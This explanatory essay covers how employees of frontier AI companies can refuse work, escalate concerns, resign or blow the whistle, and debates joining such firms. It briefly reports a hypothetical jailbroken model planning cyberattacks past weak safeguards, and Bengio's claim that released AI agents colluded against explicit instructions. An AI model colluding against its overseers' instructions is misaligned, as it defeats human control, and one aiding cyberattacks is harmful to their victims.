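# How employees of AI companies can act for safety: refusing work, raising concerns, resigning and speaking publicly

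## What employees can do, and what holds them back

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Many of the people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe work for these companies, usually arguing that they can make the technology safer from inside. That argument holds only if employees who see something dangerous can do something about it. Their ability to act depends on employment law, contracts, money and colleagues at least as much as on courage.

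Suppose a researcher who tests new models for dangerous abilities learns on a Friday that the company will release its next model in ten days. In one round of tests, the model helped plan a cyberattack that the team thought would have worked, and nobody has had time to repeat the tests with the final safeguards in place. The manager considers the risk acceptable. The researcher disagrees but isn't certain, and has to decide what to do on Monday.

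*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a more serious version of this case. A routine internal test shows that a model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards). Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, then misstates the test results in public. Even then, Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The researcher with the unfinished tests has a weaker case, because nobody has lied, there is probably no crime, and the manager may turn out to be right about the risk.

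The choice matters to people outside the company because they can't see the evidence. Independent researchers can probe a model once it is public, but before release they have only what the company tells them. Even afterwards, they can't tell which tests the company skipped, or see the results it left out or the models it uses only internally. Bullock and Arnold argue that often the only people able to identify a model's risks will be those who helped build it. Governments could also learn about these risks through tests before release, outside audits and mandatory incident reports, but in mid-2025 the US required hardly any of this, and state laws have since added only some of it. Bullock and Arnold also point to securities trading, which regulators understand far better than AI, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since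 2012. Regulators probably need insiders even more in AI.

### Four ways to act

The researcher can refuse a task, such as signing the test report. This usually requires the least sacrifice. The manager will hear about the refusal, and perhaps the team will too. If someone else can do the work, the release goes ahead on time, and the researcher may get a worse performance review, be transferred or, at the extreme, lose their job. Refusal has more effect when few others have the skill, or when the company's own rules require that researcher's signature. In its career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), the nonprofit 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as a sign that talent is a bottleneck for them. If so, some refusals would hurt the companies, especially if several employees refused together.

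Escalation means taking a concern above one's manager but within the company, to executives, a reporting channel or the board. It reaches the people who can delay the release. It is also harder on the researcher, who has gone over the manager's head and will have to keep working with them. The company can run the missing tests, or hear the researcher out and release anyway. It can also retaliate by dismissing or demoting the researcher, cutting their pay or harming them in some other way. Even if the researcher doesn't change the decision, raising the concern in writing creates a record, so executives can't claim that nobody told them if harm follows.

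A researcher who resigns loses a salary, some shares, access to the models and any say in what happens next. Managers and close colleagues notice the resignation, but outsiders may not, since people in this industry change jobs often and outsiders can learn almost nothing from a departure without a stated reason. The company can hire a replacement, and it may offer the researcher money to sign an exit agreement that limits what a former employee can say.

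Speaking publicly reaches people who would otherwise hear nothing, such as journalists, legislators, customers and researchers weighing a job offer from the same company. Current employees who do it risk dismissal, and anyone who reveals internal information, including a former employee, risks a lawsuit. The company also has an advantage in replying, because it can choose which internal documents to publish, while the person speaking out can't safely quote any. A confidential report to a government agency falls between escalation and publicity. Depending on its content and recipient, it may count as a protected disclosure, which the law forbids an employer to punish.

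The order of these steps matters. An employee who raises a concern internally first can still resign or speak publicly later. Someone who resigns first loses access to the internal channels, and someone who goes to a newspaper first will probably find few executives willing to talk afterwards. But the model in this example will be released in ten days, and an internal complaint can easily take longer.

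### Dismissal and contracts

Most employment in the US is "at will", which means the employer can dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids the reason, as it does for race, sex or a protected disclosure. The law doesn't protect an employee merely for disagreeing with a manager about whether safety tests were good enough. The employer also doesn't have to state a reason, so a dismissed employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the complaint was the cause.

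Bullock and Arnold doubted in mid-2025 that the employee in their hypothetical would have any legal recourse after reporting the test results in confidence to the right government agency and then losing the job. California's whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at these companies, protected only reports of lawbreaking (the state has since passed a law aimed at AI developers). But the at-will rule leaves the researcher equally free to quit. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher with rare skills can often start elsewhere within weeks.

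Contracts restrict what employees can say more than their freedom to leave. A confidentiality agreement, which employees normally sign on joining, forbids disclosing the company's non-public information and still binds them after they leave. It would cover the researcher's test results, but not an opinion based on published facts, such as that the company has now released three models without the tests it had promised. A non-disparagement agreement would cover that opinion too, since it forbids criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. Companies typically ask employees to sign one when they leave, in return for severance pay, though until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign one or lose shares they had already earned.

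Bullock and Arnold note that agreements of both kinds are common in the technology industry, and that companies often word them so broadly that they seem to forbid even reports to the authorities. A court might well refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower. But employees have to decide whether to speak up before any court has ruled, and the prospect of being sued by a very rich company can be enough to keep them quiet. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's agreements also barred people from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Under such a term, outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they have no complaints or because they have signed away the right to make them.

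### Shares

Much of the pay at these companies is equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which employees earn gradually. Equity they have earned is "vested", and they lose the unvested rest if they leave. Under a common four-year schedule in the technology industry, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year, with nothing before then, and a forty-eighth vests each month after that. A researcher who joined eighteen months ago with a grant now worth $4 million would have vested a quarter plus six forty-eighths of it, which is 37.5%, or $1.5 million. Resigning now would mean giving up the other $2.5 million. If the researcher stayed six more months, another $500,000 would vest, but there would then be a similar reason to stay longer. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay after they think they should leave, and calls this by its usual name, "golden handcuffs".

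Vested shares can also keep people at a company if there is nowhere to sell them. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff depend on it to arrange sales, and they may owe tax on the shares before they can sell any (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). OpenAI and Anthropic have eased this problem by organising sales where current and former staff can sell their shares for cash. By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight of these sales in five years, paying its employees more than $9 billion. In August it bought back roughly $7 billion more in shares from current and former staff, according to press reports carried by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026, *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性*).

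These sums are unevenly distributed. *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr (36氪), gives the most detailed account of one sale, though it relies on unnamed market sources and so deserves some caution. By its account, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. OpenAI let people sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so recent hires couldn't sell any.

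Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than people who joined this year. Employees can't sell all their shares at once. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) describes a staggered lock-up, a period in which existing holders have agreed not to sell. On the first day of trading, current and former employees and consultants, together with officers and the directors who aren't founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The lock-up ends for further batches in December, January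 and February, and then after each earnings report over the following year.

The listing has made leaving much easier for people who have been at Anthropic for years, but has done less for recent hires, because a lock-up only delays a sale, while unvested equity is lost on resignation. Someone who has already sold $8 million of shares can afford to quit, and their manager knows it. People who still hold shares after leaving lose money if the public becomes alarmed about the company, which gives them another reason to leave quietly. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent evaluators, the obvious next employers for a safety researcher, may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in the company.

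### Visas and colleagues

Many researchers in the US are foreigners whose right to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship, often through the H-1B visa for skilled workers. If the job ends, the holder generally has up to sixty days to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country. If the holder leaves, family members on dependent visas have to leave too. Changing employers is fairly easy with an offer in hand, so the main risks are being dismissed suddenly and having to restart an application for permanent residence. These researchers have good reason to line up another offer before complaining to anyone.

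Employees also hold back because they need their colleagues' goodwill, a constraint that no contract mentions. A safety researcher needs engineers to answer questions, managers to grant computing time and product teams to invite them to the meetings where they set release dates. Employees lose some of that goodwill when they object. 80,000 Hours advises people to speak up but to pick their battles, because some objections could hurt their chances of advancement. It guesses that criticism counts for more when it comes from someone who is visibly good at the job. That seems right, and it implies that employees who have rarely objected before are in the best position to do so.

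Working at an AI company can also change what people believe, though more slowly. Companies tend to hire people who already trust their plans, and new staff then spend their days among colleagues who think the risks are under control. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs because they expected employees to adopt their colleagues' views without being persuaded by arguments. The 80,000 Hours guide advises employees to maintain friends, savings and intellectual influences outside the firm, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave.

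### Exit and voice

The standard account of the choice between leaving and complaining comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked how an organisation in decline finds out that something is wrong and recovers. Its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, and managers then notice the missing staff or revenue. Or they can stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Voice takes more effort but gives managers more information, since they can learn from a complaint which test the company skipped, and not just that somebody is unhappy, as they would from a resignation.

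The possibility of exit strengthens voice. A manager has little reason to listen to someone who can't leave, and somewhat more reason to listen to someone with another offer. But if leaving is too easy, people won't bother to complain. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people try voice for longer than they otherwise would. Complaint should therefore work best when an employee could leave but would much rather stay, and the manager knows both things. A manager may not believe that the researcher with $2.5 million unvested would leave.

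Actual departures can do the opposite, because the people who care most about quality, and who complained most, tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway's managers barely felt the lost revenue because the state covered the losses. Something similar could happen at a frontier AI company. If the ten researchers who worry most about testing resign over two years and the company easily replaces them, the next release will meet less resistance than the last one.

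*Taking voice seriously*, an essay written after the book's fiftieth anniversary, adds that restricting exit can provoke voice, because people who find it hard to leave have a reason to organise. It expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, but sees a problem when leaving is possible but hard. The essay is about public services, so applying it to companies is a stretch, but employees with half-vested shares seem to be in a similar position. They have less need to organise because they can leave, but they would lose so much money by leaving that few people expect them to.

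Hirschman also explained why people stay too long. A customer can escape a bad restaurant by eating elsewhere, but an official who resigns from a government at war still lives with the war, and an employee who leaves a company building dangerous AI still lives with what the company releases. So the worse the organisation gets, the stronger the case for staying can look, because it might do even more harm without that person's moderating influence. Hirschman's example was the Johnson administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in office and kept objecting, and their colleagues came to expect the objections and discount them in advance. A manager at an AI company can discount a researcher's objections in the same way if the manager is sure the researcher will never resign.

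## The case for and against working inside a frontier AI company

The researcher with the unfinished tests could have avoided the problem by turning down the job. Many people who fear advanced AI think that anyone who shares their fear should refuse such jobs. Others think that refusing makes a catastrophe more likely. The two sides have argued for years, and more heatedly since October 2026, when one of the founders of modern AI asked safety-minded staff to leave.

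### Reasons to join

The best reason to work inside a frontier AI company is probably access. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model will deceive its users needs access to the model, and company staff get it before outsiders. Staff also get computing power, experimental tools and contact with the people who trained the model. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the highest-impact ones available, for people who suit them. Its list includes technical safety research, some policy research, information security, and work on safety frameworks. Information security here means protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Safety frameworks are a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. A good security engineer makes theft less likely even if the company as a whole does more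 harm than good.

Safety frameworks are also the best example of influence from inside. Anthropic wrote the first one in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own within the following year. If so, a few people drafting one company's rules influenced the rules at three companies, although adopting a framework is much easier than following it. 80,000 Hours is less optimistic about everyday influence. It says an employee can become part of a company's conscience, but that complaints and resignations often won't change anything and can backfire, so the hope of changing decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job.

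A larger hope is that a careful company could do things nobody else can, such as testing its own models for danger and reporting any it finds credibly, or using early models to strengthen other people's defences. To do this, the company must stay near the frontier, which means continuing to build. In January 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that many leaders of the big AI companies share his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do nothing positive with AI unless they remain at the frontier.

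The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks an applicant can decide whether to join an AI company without settling whether the company is good. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the written guidelines behind it, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, and feels worse when he imagines the current AI industry without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he says this question is not "a decisive crux", because his decision depends on whether his own work there would do good. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

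A doctor can do good in a prison that ought not to exist, so in general it must be possible to do good inside such an institution. But the doctor's work doesn't help the prison hold more people, and the argument is weaker when an employee's contribution is harder to separate from the company's. At an AI company the two can be very hard to separate, because customers pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask.

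Carlsmith, who has studied risks from AI for seven years, is also unsure how much the direct work in his own job is worth. He thinks most of the danger of an AI takeover probably comes from models that disobey their guidelines, so better guidelines may not reduce it much. He gives this concern some weight but took the job anyway, partly because guidelines also affect other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power, and partly because he expected to learn how the companies really work.

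### What the job costs everyone else

The simplest objection to working at a frontier AI company is that nearly every job there speeds up the development of the systems these companies are trying to build, which could cause a catastrophe, and so leaves everyone else less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours, which recommends some of these jobs, calls this argument very powerful. It applies most clearly to capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful, but it also applies to sales and fundraising.

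Safety staff can also help make models more capable and easier to sell. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to control models, but it also helped turn them into products people wanted to buy. A test of whether a model can hack into networks can become a target for the team training the next model. Some critics conclude that most safety work at these companies makes the next model fit to sell without solving the harder problem of controlling systems smarter than people. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of research on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) reduces risk on balance, but adds that people disagree sharply about which research does.

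80,000 Hours makes two further qualifications in its guide. The first is that some capabilities work matters less. In the guide's 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours considered bigger training runs the main driver of progress and thought that work done after the initial training contributed less. Reinforcement learning at that later stage has since become a major source of new abilities, so an applicant shouldn't assume that a post-training job is fairly harmless. The second is that slower progress now could mean faster progress later, because computer chips would keep accumulating and someone could eventually use them all at once. That may be true, but it's hard to see how one applicant could know which effect is larger. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid jobs whose primary effect is to speed up AI progress, with some exceptions.

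Employees known to work on safety can also do harm by making their company look safer than it is. This matters mostly for well-known people like Carlsmith, who had written for years about the danger of AI seizing power before Anthropic hired him. He accepts that people may read more approval into his move than he feels, and he wrote his essay partly to correct that. In it, he says that he worries more about misaligned AI than Anthropic's typical employee or leader does and would plausibly push harder for regulation, but most people who hear that Anthropic hired him won't read the essay.

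Carlsmith also took precautions against drifting towards his colleagues' views. Most importantly, he published his own views before he joined, so that he and others can compare them with what he thinks later. He also agreed with Anthropic beforehand on what he could publish without its approval. He won't promise never to adopt his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. That is reasonable, but people who have merely absorbed their colleagues' views tend to explain the change in the same way as people who were persuaded by arguments. Most new employees presumably also expect to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, and some of them must be wrong.

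Carlsmith worries that gathering so many safety researchers at Anthropic encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticise the company, and leaves the field exposed if that one company goes wrong. He decided to join anyway because he thought the job there suited him much better. Organisations that check AI companies from outside also need these researchers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 for METR, an independent evaluator, and argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

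### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Many applicants respond to the criticism that they would accelerate AI development by arguing that if they refuse the job, someone else will take it and the company will lose nothing. 80,000 Hours considers this argument fairly weak. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. Having more good applicants also increases the total amount of work done, especially at companies short of talent. And most people think it wrong to do something harmful even if another person would do it otherwise.

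In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026), Yair Halberstadt, a software engineer, argues that people worried about AI should take alignment jobs at AI companies. He grants that the alignment work companies do today may speed them up without making far more powerful AI safe. But if a worried person declines such a job, he says, someone equally talented and less worried will accept it, and OpenAI won't slow down at all. He adds that the replacement will choose problems that help get the current model released over research that might still work on a far more capable one.

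In a footnote, Halberstadt asks whether the same reasoning would justify capabilities work, and admits that he has no clear-cut answer. There is one, because the replaceability argument depends on what two people would do differently in the same job. If a worried candidate and the alternative hire would both spend the year making training cheaper, hiring the worried one changes nothing, and the argument gives no reason to accept the job. It can give a reason to accept a safety job, since two safety researchers with different worries could spend the year on quite different things.

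A commenter on Halberstadt's post raised a better objection. If the replacements are just as good, worried people can leave the jobs to them and go to organisations such as METR, where probably only worried people will work. The commenter doesn't think the replacements are as good, and has the impression that companies sometimes leave alignment jobs unfilled or give them to clearly weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that this matters only to someone who would be much better than the next candidate, and that he was writing for people whose alternative, like his own, is an ordinary programming job. People who already have a useful safety job elsewhere should therefore keep it.

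An applicant can't consistently claim both that the company badly needs their skills and that their refusal would make no difference. If the company can easily find someone equally skilled, the applicant adds something only by choosing different problems to work on and being more willing to object.

### Bengio's appeal

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his research on deep learning underlies today's models. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and to those who had learned from his work.

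He starts by admitting that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote, if they existed, and that others would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

Bengio says he isn't judging the people who stay. He concedes that they have "real reasons to continue", above all much more information and far greater resources than the public has. He asks them to think honestly about whether their work may be contributing to a disaster, and whether they want to be part of that. In his view, the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

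The week before, Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his, and Altman told the council that "we have a choice in front of us." Bengio argues that leaders who truly believed this would have acted differently. He writes that the companies have given safety research a lower priority and have released agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that colluded with each other against explicit instructions. He compares the situation with 1946, when the US offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

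He accepts that shareholders, profit and competition constrain the executives. But he rejects the argument that the US has to build the technology before China does, and each company's claim that it alone would use it morally, because no country or company is prepared to build it safely. He does not expect enough regulation in time either. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, on the fatalism that kept colleagues from leaving.

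Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. It had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and the letter mentions a plan to raise billions more. He told his readers that LawZero lacked time "and people like you".

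That gives him an interest in the answer, but it also strengthens his case. Someone who leaves for LawZero gives up less than someone who leaves with nowhere to go, provided LawZero's approach works. Sceptics doubt that it can keep up with companies that have far more money. In August 2026 alone, OpenAI spent roughly thirty times LawZero's government funding on buying back staff shares. His concession is harder to answer, because the information and resources he mentions are most of the reason to work inside a frontier company, and an employee who leaves loses access to them.

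His confession is useful to people on both sides. He was a university professor during the years he describes, so attachment to one's work can distort judgement even without company shares or company colleagues. It can also affect people who move to a nonprofit with a favourite technical plan.

### Whether only the unworried would be left

The essayist Scott Alexander attacked a broader form of Bengio's view three weeks later in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he defines as the position that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals won't, and that worried employees should quit whatever their role and however much better their company is than the others.

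Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a fallback in case governments don't agree to one. The companies that care most about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead over everyone else lasted, perhaps two months or six. During the pause they would do alignment research with nearly superintelligent AI, and they would release the result just before their rivals caught up. He admits the plan is dangerous. It depends on the leading companies having good alignment teams and executives who really do stop. He thinks people who urge worried staff to quit are giving up this fallback for almost no increase in the chance of a global pause.

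A hypothetical example shows why this worries him. A company has 2,000 researchers, 200 of them seriously worried, and all 200 leave without being replaced. The work slows by at most 10%, and by less if many of them did safety research, but the share of worried people in meetings about release dates falls from a tenth to zero. The company has lost the employees most likely to object, just as Hirschman's railway lost the customers most likely to complain.

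But nobody decides for all 200. If 20 of them resign and say why, 180 remain, and their managers learn that such people do leave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relies on this difference between everyone leaving and some people leaving in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that a fully successful campaign to make worried people stop would hurt the fallback. He is unsure whether smaller changes would help or hurt, but he expects reasonable versions to help even the fallback. He thinks it is obvious that public resignations work as an alarm, and that a person needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

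The fallback is also weaker if the alignment researchers who stay would never leave. At the critical moment, executives would have to give up months of lead and a great deal of money, and they are more likely to do so if the alignment team would otherwise walk out. A team that would never leave can do excellent research and still have no way to make the company use those months for it.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He sees little practical difference between the fallback and ordinary racing, since in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and so should build powerful AI first. He would rather people act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Employees who stay because they trust their own company most may fail this test, since staff at OpenAI, Anthropic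 and Google DeepMind could all reason this way and together keep all three companies racing.

Alexander replied that he had always put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second, and accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. Ben Pace quotes the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and describes Alexander's position as support for the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

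Some of the disagreement comes from conflating the demand that a company stop advancing its models with the demand that its safety researchers leave. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), defends a pause in which a company stops making its models more capable, moves its people to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Such a pause needs safety researchers to still be there, so a person can consistently support it and want them to stay. Carlsmith makes a similar point in defence of his move, arguing that companies can help restrain AI development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But companies also have strong reasons not to do this, and somebody inside would have to press them.

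Resigning probably does the least good when a safety researcher leaves quietly, because the company loses an objector and outsiders learn nothing. When a capabilities researcher leaves, capabilities work slows a little and scrutiny of it may not decrease.

### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show which of these disagreements matter for a particular job. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes are meaningful.

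Net value = D + p·r·e − A − L

The net value of working inside a frontier AI company can be estimated as D + (p × r × e) − A − L. D is the good done by direct safety work, A is the harm from acceleration, and L is the harm from lending credibility. The term in brackets is the expected value of speaking up, where p is the chance that the employee comes across serious wrongdoing, r is the chance that they then act, and e is the value of acting. If D is 3, A is 4, L is 1, p is 0.2 and e is 20 for a researcher who tests models, the net value is 3 + 4r − 4 − 1, or 4r − 2, so the job does more good than harm only if r is above 0.5. For the same daily safety research, the net value is +1.6 if the researcher would act nine times in ten and −1.2 if they would act one time in five.

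The value of r rises if the person has savings, another employer ready to hire them, a contract that leaves them free to criticise, and a right to stay in the country that doesn't depend on the job. Halberstadt advises people to publish their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account.

The value of acting, e, depends more on other people. It is higher if a regulator has the power to stop a release, if colleagues will act at the same time, or if the evidence would convince someone who has never trained a model. If e doubles to 40, r needs to exceed only 0.25. If e falls to 10, even someone certain to act only breaks even. Seniority helps because companies tend to restrict their most sensitive information, but senior people usually have more money at stake and so perhaps a lower r. An employee may also get only one chance. Even if the law prevents dismissal, managers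 can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so people are tempted to wait for a clearer case. But danger may build up gradually, and a clear case may come too late or never.

In some jobs r hardly matters:

| Role (all values invented) | D | A | L | p·e | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer protecting model weights | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | None: positive even at r = 0 |
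| Safety tester | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Above 0.5 |
| Famous safety researcher | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Above 0.5 |
| Researcher making training cheaper | 0 | 12 | 1 | 4 | Impossible: more than 1 |

D is large enough to justify the security engineer's job even if they never object to anything. The researcher who makes training cheaper does more harm than good because of A, since no amount of courage later would make up for the acceleration. The famous researcher lends the company more credibility than the tester does, but would also get more attention by speaking out, and with these numbers the two effects cancel out.

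So far the sum compares the job with an alternative that does no good or harm. If the tester could do work worth 1 at an outside evaluator, r would have to exceed 0.75 for the company job to be better. If the outside work were worth 2, no value of r would be high enough. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic was about what else he could have done.

Replaceability can strengthen the case for taking the job. Suppose that, if the tester declines, the company hires someone who does safety work worth 2, accelerates AI just as much, lends no credibility and has an r of only 0.1. The acceleration then happens either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The tester adds 1 in safety work and subtracts 1 in credibility, so taking the job does some good if r is above 0.1, meaning the tester is more likely to speak up than the replacement. If nobody would fill the job, the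 threshold goes back to 0.5. Whom the company would otherwise hire, if anyone, is hard for the applicant to check, but it changes the threshold more than most of the moral arguments could.

Applicants can learn more about r, but they probably overestimate it, because people easily imagine acting bravely in a job they don't yet have. The value of r can also fall after they join, as they earn more, come to like their colleagues and get used to risks that would once have alarmed them.

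## Deciding in advance when to quit

People who worry that a job will change them can write down beforehand what would make them leave. Later they can compare events with what they wrote, which makes it harder to make excuses for staying than if they just asked themselves every few months whether things had become bad enough.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, has published part of such a list. He wrote some of it before he joined and added to it as new topics came up. He would quit if he came to think Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also quit if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, or if it severely or wilfully violated its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about it. The Trust is a separate body of up to five people that elects most of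 Anthropic's directors.

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes hard lines, where a particular event settles the matter, from soft lines, where he must use his best judgement. For a soft line, he may also write down which considerations he can base that judgement on. Above all, he won't count his pay or the donations he has pledged as a reason against leaving or speaking out. He didn't label the published conditions as hard or soft, but whether he has lost trust in leaders is clearly a matter of judgement. The end of the Trust comes closest to a hard line, although somebody still has to decide whether a replacement is good.

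A hard line, which names the specific actions that would make an employee quit, doesn't cover equally bad actions the employee didn't think to name. A soft line leaves the employee to judge whether the company has crossed it, and the prospect of losing their salary gives them a reason to decide that it hasn't.

He also declined to publish a full or exact list. Managers can't take account of a line they don't know about, but if they know exactly where it is, they can go right up to it.

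Carlsmith has a narrower condition, based on his publishing terms with Anthropic. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, such as the guidelines for Claude. He can publish anything else without approval, including essays on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI.

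Outsiders can partly check this, because they would notice if Carlsmith stopped speaking publicly. But he expects social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to make speaking somewhat harder anyway. If he publishes half as much next year, even he may find it hard to tell whether he was busy or had become cautious. A request from Anthropic to drop an essay that isn't about his work would be a much clearer signal.

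### Shares as a conflict of interest

A reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave ought to make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he wouldn't turn down that much money casually. He wants to give some of it away, and he also mentioned security, his family, perhaps having children, and funding his own projects.

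He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Companies could pay safety staff the same total in cash. If they don't, safety researchers who give up their equity will earn far less than colleagues in capabilities work, and people who care about both safety and money may choose capabilities. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about it, and perhaps give them up later.

Postponing the decision is a problem because shares usually get harder to give up over time. If Anthropic uses the common schedule, under which nothing vests in the first year, Carlsmith's first shares vested at about the time of the stock market listing. He would have done better to set a date for the decision.

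Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that their social environment and a stable, high-status job probably mattered much more. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. That's true, but the employee may still be right about which influence is bigger. If so, giving up shares would remove only a small part of the bias. Holding shares may even help an employee argue for caution inside the company, because they can tell colleagues that they stand to lose money too.

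Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict either. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has $1 million in unvested equity, has pledged half of it, and would get the full match. Resigning would cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. A generous person therefore has a larger reason to stay than a selfish one, and that reason feels far more respectable. Hatfield-Dodds was wise to exclude pledged donations as well as pay.

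### The Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The Trust exists to ensure that most directors take the mission seriously. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the Trust as it worked shortly before the listing. The Trust owns a single share of a special class, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation lets other shareholders override the Trust, and they can't convert its share into an ordinary one without its consent. The trustees choose their own successors. But the agreement that governs the Trust wasn't public, and loops presumed that it gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust.

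Before the listing, a commenter told Hatfield-Dodds that the Trust wasn't providing meaningful oversight and that Anthropic's leaders had strong control over who joined the board. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim about control simply false. The leaders might have influence if the trustees trusted their advice, but the Trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, and nobody could remove that right without its approval. Trustees also received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it.

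The commenter accepted that the Trust's formal power was very strong but doubted that the trustees used it, since they had been slow to fill seats and weren't working on the Trust full time. The commenter wanted the Trust to have its own staff, including a safety researcher Anthropic couldn't fire. A longer critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, also describes Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to investor influence.

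The Trust has since gained some powers and become subject to a new check. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it regular briefings, the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers, which should make the trustees better informed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions.

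The new check, which came with the listing, applies to one designated seat among the Trust's four, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Four seats are the smallest majority on a board of seven, so employees could decide whether the Trust controls the board.

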